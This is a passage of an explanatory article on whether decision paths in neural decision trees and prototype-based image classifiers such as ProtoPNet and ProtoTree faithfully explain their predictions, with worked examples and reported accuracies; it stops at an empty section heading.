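# Interpreting decision paths in neural decision trees and prototype-based models

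## Decision trees, prototypes and the idea of a built-in explanation

Decision trees and prototype-based models are two families of classifiers, programs that assign an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. A decision tree chooses the class through a sequence of simple tests, while a prototype-based model compares the input with examples kept from its training. Researchers have combined both with neural networks, hoping to get a network's accuracy and an explanation that a person can follow.

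### A tree with three questions

Suppose a decision tree has to separate four North American birds. It first tests whether the chest is red. If it is, the tree tests whether the wings are black, which separates the scarlet tanager (black wings) from the northern cardinal. If the chest is not red, the tree tests whether it is white, which separates the white-breasted nuthatch (white chest) from the American crow.

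A node is a point where a test decides which branch the bird takes. This tree has three nodes, and the topmost is the root. A leaf is an end point, which holds a single class in this tree and a probability for each class in other trees. A decision path is the sequence of tests and outcomes from the root to one leaf. For the tanager, the path is "red chest, yes; black wings, yes".

People rarely write such tests by hand. CART, the standard learning algorithm since 1984, searches labelled examples for the one test that best separates the classes, splits the examples by that test, and repeats the search within each group. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) gives a typical example, a tree trained on simulated data to decide whether a bank should grant credit. The tree refuses any applicant who already has a loan with the bank. For other applicants, it first requires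 a balance of at least 10,354.5 and then an age above 26.5. An applicant's path through the tree lists every condition checked, in order.

This is why people have long treated the path as an explanation. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, trace trees' reputation for interpretability back at least to the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote that "on interpretability, trees rate an A+". Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, say a tree's classification is easy to explain because it depends on a fairly short sequence of decisions, each based directly on the input data.

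Decision trees deserve their reputation for interpretability only under certain conditions. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that a node translates into plain text ("all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150") only if the inputs themselves mean something to the reader. The size of the tree also matters. A full tree with ten levels of tests has 1,023 nodes, but each path through it has only ten, so finding out why one applicant failed is easier than understanding the whole tree. Lipton concludes that trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep one may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

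### Why pixels defeat an ordinary tree

In the bank's table, the column "balance" means the same thing for every customer. A digital photograph is also a row of numbers, but its columns have no fixed meaning. The pixel at a given position may show a feather in one picture and sky in the next, and if the bird moves slightly to the left, every test on a single pixel applies to a different part of the bird. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) attributes the strength of trees on tables partly to individual columns carrying information that blending them would distort. In photographs, the information lies in patterns across many pixels.

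Decision trees are less accurate than neural networks even on very easy images, such as the small grey pictures of handwritten digits in MNIST. *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024) reports 86.00% accuracy for a CART tree on the raw MNIST pixels, against 99.87% for the best neural network it cites. Letting each node weigh all the pixels at once narrows the gap but does not close it. Frosst and Hinton trained a tree of this kind that reached 94.45%, while their neural network reached 99.21%. They attribute the difference to the way a tree divides its data. Eight levels of tests split MNIST's 60,000 training images among 256 leaves, an average of about 234 each, so the lower nodes learn from few examples and tend to pick up accidents of the sample.

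Larger natural images are much harder for any method that treats pixels as table columns. *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (2026) tested TabPFN v3, a recent non-tree model built for tables, on photographs from 100 classes. With 100 training examples per class, it reached 11.2% accuracy, compared with 1% for guessing. The model had sampled only about half of the pixels, but compressing each photograph so that it could use the whole image added only about two percentage points. According to the paper, the model lacked a spatial prior, a built-in assumption about how pixels relate to each other in space.

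### Backbones and latent patches

Neural networks for images do have such assumptions built in. These networks are stacks of layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer below into new numbers. The last layer converts the result into a score for each class. *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) defines the backbone as everything before that last layer. A feature vector is the list of numbers that the backbone produces to describe an image or a region of an image.

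In the models most relevant here, the backbone preserves spatial position. It turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding one feature vector, often of 256 numbers. Each of these 49 vectors is called a latent patch, "latent" because it exists only inside the network and "patch" because its cell corresponds to a region of the photograph, roughly a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The correspondence is loose because each vector also depends on pixels outside its square.

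One remedy for the weakness of trees is to grow them on backbone features instead of pixels. Wan and colleagues tried this with a mid-sized network. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the tree reached 93.97% accuracy and the network 94.97%. On CIFAR100, which has a hundred classes, the tree reached 64.45% and the network 75.92%. Good features therefore largely overcome the ordinary tree's weakness on the simpler task, but only partly on the harder one.

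They also make the tree unreadable. A node that once tested for a red chest now tests whether the 118th number in a feature vector exceeds a threshold, and nobody knows what that number stands for. The path is as short as before, but it no longer meets Lipton's condition because its steps can't be put into words.

### Classifying by resemblance

Prototypes can give such a step a meaning again. The idea is old and does not need neural networks. A program can store labelled examples, measure how close a new input is to each, and choose the class of the closest. A prototype is a stored item that stands for many others, such as the average of a group. The explanation is then a precedent, for example that a bird was classified as a sparrow because it resembles a stored sparrow.

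*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to parts of images. The paper likens this to how radiologists compare a suspected tumour with typical tumour images, or how a birdwatcher might justify "clay-colored sparrow" by pointing to the bird's head and wing bars. Its network, ProtoPNet, learns feature vectors, called prototypes, that represent such parts. It compares them with patches of a new photograph's latent representation and adds up the evidence for each class. The reader sees each prototype as a patch cut from a training photograph.

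*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduces ProtoTree, a tree in which each node holds one prototype. A photograph's route through the tree depends on how strongly it matches the prototype at each node. The path is in effect a series of questions like those about the tanager, with a picture in place of the words "red chest".

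### Explanations built in and explanations added afterwards

Researchers usually explain a neural network post hoc, which means they fit an explanation to it from outside after training. A common example is the saliency map, a picture that marks the pixels to which a chosen output of the network is most sensitive. Another is a simpler model that imitates the network.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case against relying on post-hoc explanations of black-box models. An imitation that agrees with the original model on 90% of cases misdescribes it on the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. Even where the two agree, they may reach their outputs differently. In Rudin's example, a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history without using race. Because both correlate with race in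 the data, a rule that mentions race could reproduce the model's outputs fairly accurately but would badly mislead a judge about how the model computed them. Saliency maps show which parts of an image affect a network's output, but not how the network uses them. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

Rudin's alternative is a model constrained from the start so that its own computation can serve as the explanation. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree follow this approach. Whether an explanation is built in also depends on how people use the model, not only on its form. Frosst and Hinton trained a tree to imitate a neural network, then discarded the network and used the tree to make predictions, so the tree's path is part of the computation. If they had kept the network for the predictions and shown the tree's path alongside,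 the same path would have been a post-hoc explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, accept the distinction but warn against assuming that a built-in explanation is accurate. Many researchers had regarded attention weights, the numbers a language model uses to weight the words of its input, as inherently interpretable until experiments cast doubt on this. They argue that a built-in explanation has to pass the same tests as any other. This seems right, because a model can contain a readable component that does not account for its output.

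### Faithful, sufficient and usable

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model used to reach its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since almost any method fails on some input. People cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because if they knew how the model reached its answer, they would not need the explanation.

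An explanation is logically sufficient if its conditions guarantee the prediction for every input that meets them. Every full path in an ordinary tree is sufficient, because all inputs that satisfy its tests arrive at the same leaf, but it may include unnecessary conditions. Izza and colleagues describe a small tree that predicts from the weather whether people will play tennis. It tests humidity first and, if humidity is high, tests the outlook. On a humid, overcast day, the path is "if humidity is high and the outlook is overcast, predict play". But the tree predicts play on overcast days at any humidity, so "overcast" alone is enough. The path accurately records that the program checked humidity, but a reader could easily conclude that humidity made a difference.

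A truthful display of prototype matches may still not be sufficient to explain the model's prediction. ProtoPNet uses 2,000 prototypes on the standard bird dataset. If a display shows only the ten best matches, their scores are accurate, but the other 1,990 also affect the result, so another photograph with the same ten scores could be assigned to a different class.

Only studies with people can show whether a person can use an explanation, and the standard varies. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts a demanding standard from Lipton, which requires that a person can inspect the whole model and calculate its output for a given input. Wan and colleagues require only that a person can tell when the model has made a sizable mistake.

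Success on either standard is weak evidence of faithfulness. In a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Conversely, a printout of every number in a neural network would be perfectly faithful but useless.

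### The two image collections and the claim

Most experiments on these models use the same two sets of photographs. CUB-200-2011 (CUB) contains 11,788 images of 200 bird species, and Stanford Cars contains 16,185 images of 196 car types (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*). Both are fine-grained, meaning that their classes look alike overall and differ in details such as a wing bar or a headlight, which suits a method that compares parts. CUB also records where each bird's parts are, so researchers can check whether a prototype lands on the same part across photographs. Chen and colleagues chose these datasets for ProtoPNet, and Nauta and colleagues kept them to compare results. Reusing the same datasets makes models easy to compare, but it also means that much of the evidence concerns birds and cars, with only about 59 photographs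 per bird species.

This section examines the claim that the displayed path or list of prototypes is the model's reasoning. Chen and colleagues write that their explanations "are actually used during classification", and Nauta and colleagues write that a ProtoTree "faithfully shows its entire classification behaviour".

The claim of a built-in explanation could fail in several ways, each tested by different evidence. A ProtoTree in training sends every image down both branches of every node, in varying shares, so a single displayed path leaves something out. Counts on test images show how often the path and the whole tree give the same class, and proofs can establish what a path or a list of matches guarantees. Because the model compares feature vectors while the reader compares pictures, experimenters alter pixels to find out which parts of a photograph produce a score. A high score may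 also be misleading. Nauta and colleagues themselves found that it was not always clear why the model rated an image as highly similar to a prototype, and Schlinge and colleagues cite work in which image compression alone caused problems for ProtoPNet. Schlinge and colleagues also conclude from studies with human participants that confirmation bias and subjective understanding make it hard for users to guess a model's prediction correctly.

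## How a neural decision tree sends an input to its leaves

An ordinary decision tree uses hard routing, which sends each input down exactly one branch at every node until it ends in one leaf. Most neural decision trees use soft routing, which sends every input down both branches at each node, with weights that sum to one, so the input reaches every leaf to some degree. The soft tree that Frosst and Hinton described in 2017 is the simplest to follow in full, and the other designs differ from it mainly in what their nodes contain.

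### Branch weights and path probabilities

Each node of their tree holds a filter *w*, a list with one number for every pixel, and one extra number *b*, the bias. For an image *x*, the node multiplies each pixel by the matching number in the filter, adds up the products and adds the bias. The result is a score, positive or negative, which the node converts into the weight of its right-hand branch:

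p(x) = σ(β(x·w + b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The right-hand branch receives a weight of p, and the left-hand branch receives 1 − p. A score of zero gives both branches a weight of 0.5, and a large positive score gives nearly all the weight to the right-hand branch. The constant β controls how sharply the weights change with the score.

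The path probability of a leaf is the product of the branch weights from the root to that leaf. Suppose a tree with three inner nodes receives a handwritten 8. The root gives its right branch a weight of 0.8, the right node gives its right branch 0.7, and the left node gives its right branch 0.6.

| Path from the root | Path probability | Probability of "8" at the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| right, right | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.90 |
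| right, left | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.10 |
| left, right | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.50 |
| left, left | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.20 |

The path probabilities sum to one, and the full soft tree uses them as weights to average the leaves' distributions. Here it gives "8" a probability of 0.56 × 0.90 + 0.24 × 0.10 + 0.12 × 0.50 + 0.08 × 0.20, or about 0.60.

The numbers in the last column are the same for every image because each leaf stores a probability for every class, and these probabilities are fixed after training. Frosst and Hinton call the leaves "bigots" for this reason. Only the branch weights depend on the image, so the routing is a natural explanation to show.

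Predictions are hard to explain because all the branch weights contribute to the average. A tree with eight levels of tests has 255 nodes, and a complete explanation of one prediction would involve all of them. Frosst and Hinton therefore took each prediction from the single leaf with the largest path probability, which reduced accuracy slightly.

### Why the branches are soft

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how the error would change if each adjustable number moved slightly, then moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers the error. A hard test provides no such direction. If a node sends an image right whenever its score is above zero, a slight change to the filter usually leaves the image on the same side and the error unchanged. Occasionally the image switches sides and the error jumps. With a sigmoid, the same change shifts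 a little of the image from one branch to the other, and the error changes smoothly.

Soft routing also changes the order in which a tree learns. CART chooses its tests one at a time, from the root down, and never revisits them. Frosst and Hinton choose the tree's size in advance and then adjust all its filters, biases and leaf distributions together, so an upper node can still change to suit the nodes below it.

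The inverse temperature β, which multiplies each node's score, is meant to keep the tree from making very soft decisions. A node with a score of 1 gives the right branch 73% of the weight when β is 1 and more than 99% when β is 5. Increasing β brings the soft tree closer to a hard one, but it doesn't change which branch is heavier, because the sign of the score stays the same. Training could achieve the same sharpness by enlarging the filter and the bias, so β mainly sets how sharp the decisions are at the start of training.

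Sharper splits are harder to train. At a score of 1, the slope of the branch weight is about 0.2 when β is 1 but only about 0.0005 when β is 10, so gradient descent can barely change a node that is already decisive. Recent work therefore often starts with a soft tree and hardens it later. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) begins by sending each input to several leaves, for example four, and reduces the number to one during training. After that, the routing stays fixed and only the predictors at the leaves continue to learn. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) trains soft nodes and then converts each into a hard test on the one input with the largest weight. This makes each node easy to read but discards the other inputs the soft node used, so the final tree is a different model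 from the one that was trained.

### The training loss and the penalty for idle branches

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the tree is. Frosst and Hinton describe theirs as the cross-entropy between each leaf and the target distribution, weighted by the leaf's path probability. When an image has one correct class, the cross-entropy of a leaf is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to that class. It is about 0.11 for a leaf that gives the correct class 0.90 and about 2.30 for a leaf that gives it 0.10. (The formula printed in the paper wraps a further logarithm around the weighted sum. That sum is negative, so its logarithm is undefined as a real number, and the verbal description is the one to follow.)

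For the handwritten 8 above, the weighted sum is about 0.82. The "right, left" leaf accounts for two thirds of it, although it receives only 24% of the image. Gradient descent can lower the loss by sending less of the image there or by raising that leaf's probability for "8". Other training images limit how far that probability can rise, since a leaf that mostly receives 3s must keep predicting 3.

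Frosst and Hinton found that this loss alone often left the tree stuck. One or more nodes would send almost everything to one side for every image. The sigmoid is nearly flat there, so the gradient was close to zero and the node stayed as it was, with half of its subtree unused. They added a penalty that compares each node's average split with an even one. The average counts each image in proportion to how much of it reaches the node. If α is the average share that goes right, the penalty is

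−λ(0.5 log α + 0.5 log(1 − α))

where λ sets its strength. The penalty is smallest, at 0.69λ, when the node divides its images evenly, and rises to 2.31λ when 99% go one way.

An even split is a sensible goal near the root, where many classes still have to be separated. Near the bottom, a node may have only two classes left, in unequal numbers. If nine tenths of its images are 3s and the rest are 8s, an even split would force many of the 3s into the wrong leaf. Frosst and Hinton therefore halved λ at each level down, so in a tree with eight levels, the penalty's weight at the lowest nodes is only 1/128 of its weight at the root. Lower nodes also receive less of each batch of training images, which makes their average split harder to estimate, so Frosst and Hinton averaged over a longer run of batches for deeper nodes. Both changes raised accuracy considerably.

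### What the 2017 tree achieved

The tree reached 94.45% accuracy on MNIST when trained on the true labels alone. Frosst and Hinton then used distillation, training the tree on targets that combined the true labels with the predicted probabilities of their neural network, which scored 99.21%. These targets carry more information than a label because they can indicate that a particular 3 looks somewhat like an 8. Distillation raised the tree's accuracy to 96.76%, closing about half of the gap with the network.

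Distillation helped less on other datasets. On Connect4, where the task is to predict the outcome of a board game from a position, distillation raised accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60%. On Letter, a set of capital letters described by numerical measurements, it raised the accuracy of a nine-level tree from 78.0% to 81.0%, while the group of networks that taught the tree scored 95.9%. The tree's lower accuracy seems to come more from using a single tree with fixed leaves than from soft routing. In Kontschieder, Fiterau and colleagues' *Deep Neural Decision Forests* (2015), a forest of 70 soft trees with equally simple nodes had an error of 2.92% on Letter. However, a forest averages the answers of many trees, so its answer no longer comes from a single path.

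These figures are old, and such a tree is no longer a sensible choice for accuracy on images. Soft trees are still used on problems with a modest number of meaningful inputs. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, fit small soft trees to a black-box model's behaviour around a single case, so the result is a post-hoc explanation. They start from an ordinary tree and rewrite it as a neural network with one unit for each test and one for each leaf, then soften the tests and refine them by gradient descent.

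A model with soft routing can be hard to interpret even on a small problem. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) compares classifiers on a task with just two input features. The soft tree was nearly as accurate as a neural network, but it needed more than 400 parameters, and the paper rates both as having little or no interpretability.

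### Reading a filter, and where it stops working

For MNIST, a node's filter has one number per pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture the same size as the input image. Bright and dark areas mark the pixels that push an image towards one branch or the other. Frosst and Hinton show a four-level tree in which one low node only has to separate 3s from 8s. Its filter responds to the two areas where extra strokes would join the ends of a 3 and turn it into an 8, which a reader can understand without training. On Connect4, the filter at the root separates games with pieces near the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre, so a reader learns something about the game as well as the model.

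Such a picture makes sense only in light of the node's position in the tree. The filter that separates 3s from 8s would also produce a score for a 7, but that score would mean little. The tree depends on the nodes above to send most of each 7's probability down other branches.

The display works because an MNIST digit is a light shape on a plain background, roughly centred and of a standard size, so a given pixel usually plays the same role from one image to the next. This isn't true of bird photographs, so a picture of a filter would be a blur. Nauta and colleagues point out that a node with a single layer of weights is also too weak to classify well.

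*Adaptive Neural Trees* (Tanno, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2018) tested trees on CIFAR10 in which small neural networks chose the branches but the leaves classified raw pixels. These trees misclassified between 39% and 49% of the test images. When the trees could also learn new features along the branches, the error fell to between 8% and 9%. Better routing was therefore not enough, and every tree that does well on photographs relies on learned features somewhere. The filters then apply to those features instead of pixels, so they can no longer be shown as pictures.

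### Neural networks inside the tree

Kontschieder and colleagues did this two years before Frosst and Hinton. In their deep neural decision forests, each node's score is one output of a deep network, and the sigmoid and path probabilities work as above. The whole network learns together with the trees, so its features adapt to the tests at the nodes.

Their loss is slightly different, being minus the logarithm of the averaged prediction. For the handwritten 8 it is about 0.50, compared with 0.82 under Frosst and Hinton's loss. A bad leaf raises it less, as long as the other leaves compensate. Frosst and Hinton's loss trains each leaf more strongly to predict well on its own, which suits a model whose prediction will come from one leaf.

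A gradient step on Kontschieder and colleagues' loss increases a branch's weight if the leaves below it supply a larger share of the correct class's probability than the share of the input they receive. In the example, the root sends 80% of the 8 to the right, and the leaves there supply 87% of the probability for "8", so the next step sends more of the image right. Over many images, these steps tend to push branch weights toward 0 or 1. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, many weights were still intermediate after 100 passes through the training data. After 1,000 passes, the weights had clustered near 0 and 1, and most leaves received almost nothing from any given photograph.

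The forests were accurate for their time. Kontschieder and colleagues replaced each of the three classification layers in GoogLeNet, a leading network, with ten trees. The share of photographs whose true class was missing from the model's five best guesses fell from 10.02% to 7.84%. However, the paths explain very little, because each has 15 steps, each step depends on a number computed by a deep network, and the prediction averages over 30 trees.

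Tanno and colleagues put small networks throughout a single tree. One network at each node chooses the branch, others along the branches transform the image's features as it descends, and a simple classifier at each leaf makes the prediction. A leaf's output therefore depends on the image instead of being the same for every image. Training also determines the tree's shape. Starting from the root, the program tries splitting each leaf in two or adding another layer of features above it, and keeps a change only if it lowers the error on held-out data. It then retrains the whole tree at once.

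The best single tree trained from scratch had an error of 0.64% on MNIST and 8.31% on CIFAR10. On CIFAR10, some trees learned to separate natural from man-made objects, and road vehicles from other vehicles, without being given those categories. This grouping is a real finding about where the model sends images, but it does not show what the network at a node responded to in any one image. Tanno and colleagues caution that the hierarchy people find intuitive may not be the best one for the task.

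### A hierarchy taken from a trained network

Wan and colleagues start from a trained classifier and turn only its last layer into a tree. That layer holds one list of weights per class, and the network scores a class by taking the dot product of its list and the image's feature vector. Classes with similar lists therefore get similar scores for the same image. The method pairs the classes with the most similar lists, then pairs the resulting groups, and repeats until all are joined at a root. Each group's list is the average of its classes' lists.

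At each node, the model scores the feature vector against the two groups of classes below and converts the scores into branch weights. With two branches, this is the same calculation as Frosst and Hinton's sigmoid, except that the filter is the difference between the two groups' weight vectors and the input is backbone features instead of pixels. Each class has exactly one leaf, so a leaf's path probability is the probability of its class, and the model doesn't need to average over leaves.

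The tree works well only if the network trains with it. On CIFAR100, the network reached 75.92% accuracy, and the tree built from its weights reached 61.93%. Wan and colleagues added a second loss, the cross-entropy of the path probabilities, and continued training. The tree's accuracy rose to 77.09%, slightly above the network's and well above that of an ordinary tree grown on the same kind of features. On ImageNet, the tree reached 76.60%, compared with 77.23% for the original network.

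The nodes have no names at this stage, so Wan and colleagues name them afterwards with WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. If the leaves under a node are "dog" and "cat", the node gets their closest shared category, "mammal". The procedure uses only the names of the classes, not how the node computes its weights. It also has no good name for some of the groups a network forms, because WordNet contains objects, not shared settings or shapes. For example, a network may group a fish with a boat because both appear on water, or a pencil with a wire because both are thin cylinders.

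Wan and colleagues tested some of the names on classes the model was not trained on. In a tree trained on CIFAR10, the node labelled "animal or vehicle" sent 74.79% of images from 71 new classes to the correct side. For a node labelled "carnivore or ungulate", the figure was 67.78%. The original network scored lower on the same tasks, at 66.08% and 51.37%, so the names do capture something, but they are only approximate. In a displayed path such as "animal, mammal, cat", the first two words are guesses about what the model's weights mean.

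### ViTree and its single path

In *ViTree*, Lao, Liu and colleagues (2024) object that soft trees give up the clarity of a single path. Their model starts with a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and combines information across them. Each node of the tree then selects one patch and uses it to update a feature vector that describes the whole image. Each node selects its patch separately, so different paths collect different sequences of patches. After six levels, another learned component scores the feature vectors at all the leaves and keeps the best one. The reader sees the patches selected along the path to that leaf.

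ViTree reached 92.0% on CUB, against 91.2% for the transformer by itself. It computes every path to the end and then selects one of the results, whereas an ordinary tree takes one branch at each node. The patches therefore show what went into the selected feature vector, but not why the model selected it over the others. The final prediction also mixes the tree's output with the transformer's own classification, which doesn't depend on the path, in a proportion set during training.

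Comparisons by Lao and colleagues suggest that the choice of path has little influence on accuracy. Averaging all the leaves instead of selecting one reduced accuracy on CUB only from 92.03% to 91.57%. They interpret this as support for the single path, since it scored best. It equally suggests that the other paths carry much the same information, which makes it harder to regard the selected patches as the reason for the prediction.

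### Tests written as questions

All of these designs learn their tests first, and people then have to work out what the tests mean. *Decomposing Visual Classification* (Elmansoury, Mesabah and colleagues, 2025) instead uses trees whose nodes are questions in plain English, answered by vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. A language model drafted each tree and a person corrected it. For German traffic signs, the root question is about the sign's main shape. A 20 km/h speed limit sign then follows the path "circle; red and white; contains a number; 20". The routing is hard, because each answer selects only one branch.

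Elmansoury and colleagues compared this procedure with direct prompting, in which the model receives the full list of classes and picks one. These were the results for GPT-4o, which gave the best results with the trees on traffic signs and CIFAR10:

| Images | Classes | Direct prompting | Question tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 43 | 65.97% | 50.10% |
| MNIST | 10 | 91.50% | 34.60% |
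| CIFAR10 | 10 | 87.90% | 76.00% |
| MSCOCO (everyday objects) | 80 | 69.27% | 44.81% |

A second model, Qwen-VL Max, fell from 94.40% to 29.30% on MNIST. Including the earlier questions and answers in each new prompt generally made the results worse.

Missing knowledge of the classes was not the main cause of the errors, since GPT-4o answered 98.2% of the questions on the path correctly when Elmansoury and colleagues told it the traffic sign's class. *MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to all four image collections. Models answered such questions more accurately from the class name than from the picture, by 9.5 to 13.8 percentage points depending on the model. They often failed to detect features in the image of a sign that they could correctly identify from its name.

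Errors compound under hard routing. If a model answers each question correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets through ten questions without a mistake only 60% of the time. The traffic-sign tree is up to 16 levels deep, and one wrong answer near the top rules out the correct class. Some errors came from the tree itself, which tested for a pedestrian before testing for a pedestrian with a child, so every sign with a child ended up in the wrong leaf.

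A soft tree can recover from this kind of error. In Wan and colleagues' model, a root that slightly favors the wrong branch still gives the correct one much of the probability, so a confident node further down can outweigh the mistake. The question trees trade this protection for steps anyone can read, but the path still does not show what in the picture led the model to each answer.

Direct prompting performed best in all 12 combinations of model and image collection that Mesabah and colleagues tested. The models were GPT-4o, Qwen-VL Max and the 11-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.2, all far behind the best systems of late 2026. Models that recognize visual details more accurately would take fewer wrong branches, so direct prompting's lead may well be smaller now.

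## How image prototypes serve as the tests in a classifier

Unlike the written tests in question trees, a prototype test can show the reader a stored image part, such as a bird's head, beside the matching region of a new photograph. But the reader has to work out what the two have in common, which a written test would state. ProtoPNet adds up many such comparisons to score each class, while ProtoTree uses them one at a time to choose branches.

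### From latent patches to a class score

In ProtoPNet, each prototype has the same length as a latent patch, so the model can measure the distance *d* between the two. It does this for all 49 latent patches of a photograph and converts each distance into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the score finite. If ε is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. The 49 scores form the prototype's similarity map. The model keeps only the highest, so one matching patch anywhere in the photograph is enough for a high score. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against the head of its own species and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

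ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each class. To score a class, it multiplies each prototype's best match score by a weight and adds up the results. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head prototype of that species scores 6.499 and the wing prototype 4.392. With weights of 1, these two matches would contribute about 10.9 points to the species' total. The model does this for all 200 species and chooses the one with the highest total.

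Two extra terms in the training loss shape these distances. One pulls at least one latent patch of every training photograph towards a prototype of the photograph's class, and the other pushes patches away from the prototypes of other classes. At first, each prototype has a fixed weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class, so resemblance to a prototype of one species lowers the scores of all the others. A last stage of training adjusts only the weights and shrinks the negative ones towards zero, because Chen and colleagues want the model to rely less on arguments of the form "it is this species because it does not look like that one", which ProtoTree uses routinely.

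### Giving a prototype a picture

Gradient descent can move a prototype to a point that matches no real photograph, leaving no image to show the reader. Prototype projection solves this by replacing each prototype with the nearest vector that the backbone computes for a patch of a training photograph from the same class.

Moving the prototypes can change the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that the change in scores is limited for a photograph the model classified correctly beforehand, provided the prototypes move only a short way compared with their distance from the photograph's patches. The correct class's score can then fall by at most a fixed amount, and any other class's score can rise by at most the same amount. With ten prototypes per class, that amount is between 6.9 and 8.1 points. The proof therefore guarantees an unchanged prediction only if the correct class leads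 by about 14 points or more, which is more than the woodpecker's head and wing matches contribute together. It also assumes weights of exactly 1 and 0, which a trained model only approximates.

Peng, He and Chen (2025), in *ProtoSolo*, measured the effect of projection by training ProtoPNet with and without it. Accuracy was slightly higher without projection on CUB (79.8% against 79.2%) and clearly higher on Stanford Cars (89.9% against 86.1%). However, the two figures with projection match those already published for a ProtoPNet with a smaller backbone, so projection may not account for the whole difference.

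They also argue that projection is unnecessary because unprojected prototypes stay close to real patches, but this does not seem to hold for ProtoPNet. They measured an average distance of 1.36 from a prototype to its nearest patch on CUB, and a patch that far away would score only about 0.43 on ProtoPNet's similarity scale. A reader would see a picture that is a poor match for the prototype by the model's own measure.

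After projection, the program selects which pixels to show. It runs the source photograph through the network, computes the prototype's similarity map and enlarges the 7 by 7 map to the size of the photograph. It then cuts out the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel in the top 5% of the enlarged map. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the top 5% is about 2,500 pixels, roughly the area of a 50 by 50 square. On a new photograph, the same rule draws a box around the region that best matches the prototype. Because the 5% is relative to each map, the rule produces a box however weak the best match is, so the reader also needs the score. The rule also assumes that a latent patch depends mainly on the pixels beneath it, an assumption that later experiments tested.

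### One prototype at each node

Nauta and colleagues use the same kind of prototype to route a photograph through a soft tree. Each node finds the latent patch closest to its prototype. If *d* is the distance to that patch, the right-hand branch receives a weight of

exp(−d)

and the left-hand branch receives the rest. A distance of 0.1 sends 90% of the photograph to the right, and a distance of 2 sends 14%. The two branches are equal when d is ln 2, or about 0.69. When the display says that a prototype is "present", it means that the closest patch lies within this distance.

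Every ProtoTree node uses the same cut-off, 0.69. Each node in Frosst and Hinton's tree learns a bias that shifts its cut-off, but a ProtoTree node has only its prototype. Training therefore has to adjust the backbone's features and the prototypes so that 0.69 is a useful cut-off for a red chest, a long bill and everything else the tree tests.

The leaves learn differently, by keeping a tally for every class. When a training photograph passes through the tree, each leaf supplies part of the probability that the tree gives the correct class, and the leaf adds its share of that probability to its tally for the class. The small tree in the previous section gave a handwritten 8 a probability of about 0.60. The leaf at "right, right" supplied 0.50 of that, so it would add 0.83 to its tally for "8", while the leaf at "right, left" would add only 0.04. Nauta and colleagues found that this worked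 better than training the leaves by gradient descent along with the rest of the model. They update the tallies after every batch, which roughly halves the training time compared with a separate pass through the data.

The softmax function then turns the tallies into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. This exaggerates differences, so a class whose tally is 5 higher than the next becomes about 150 times as probable. A leaf that receives almost nothing keeps tallies near zero and gives every class nearly the same probability. Consistent with this, Nauta and colleagues observed that after training, most leaves either held one class almost exclusively or were close to uniform.

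The near-uniform leaves contribute little, so the program prunes every leaf whose largest probability is 0.01 or less. With 200 species, a uniform leaf gives each one a probability of 0.005. If the program prunes all the leaves below a node, it also removes that node and its parent, which no longer has two branches. On CUB, pruning reduced a nine-level tree from 511 prototypes to about 202. On Stanford Cars, it reduced an eleven-level tree from 2,047 to about 195. Accuracy changed by less than 0.02 percentage points in both cases.

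ProtoPNet projects its prototypes repeatedly during training, but ProtoTree does so only once, at the end. By then its prototypes were already close to real patches, at an average distance of 0.002 on CUB, so projection made no measurable difference to accuracy, and the picture shown for each prototype accurately represents the vector that the tree uses.

The choice of picture is still partly arbitrary. Nauta and colleagues restrict each node to training photographs from classes that its leaves can predict, because readers can more easily compare a patch from a similar-looking bird. This increases the distance to the chosen patch by about 0.00006 on average, a negligible change for the model, but it can replace the photograph with one that looks different to a person.

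### Present and absent

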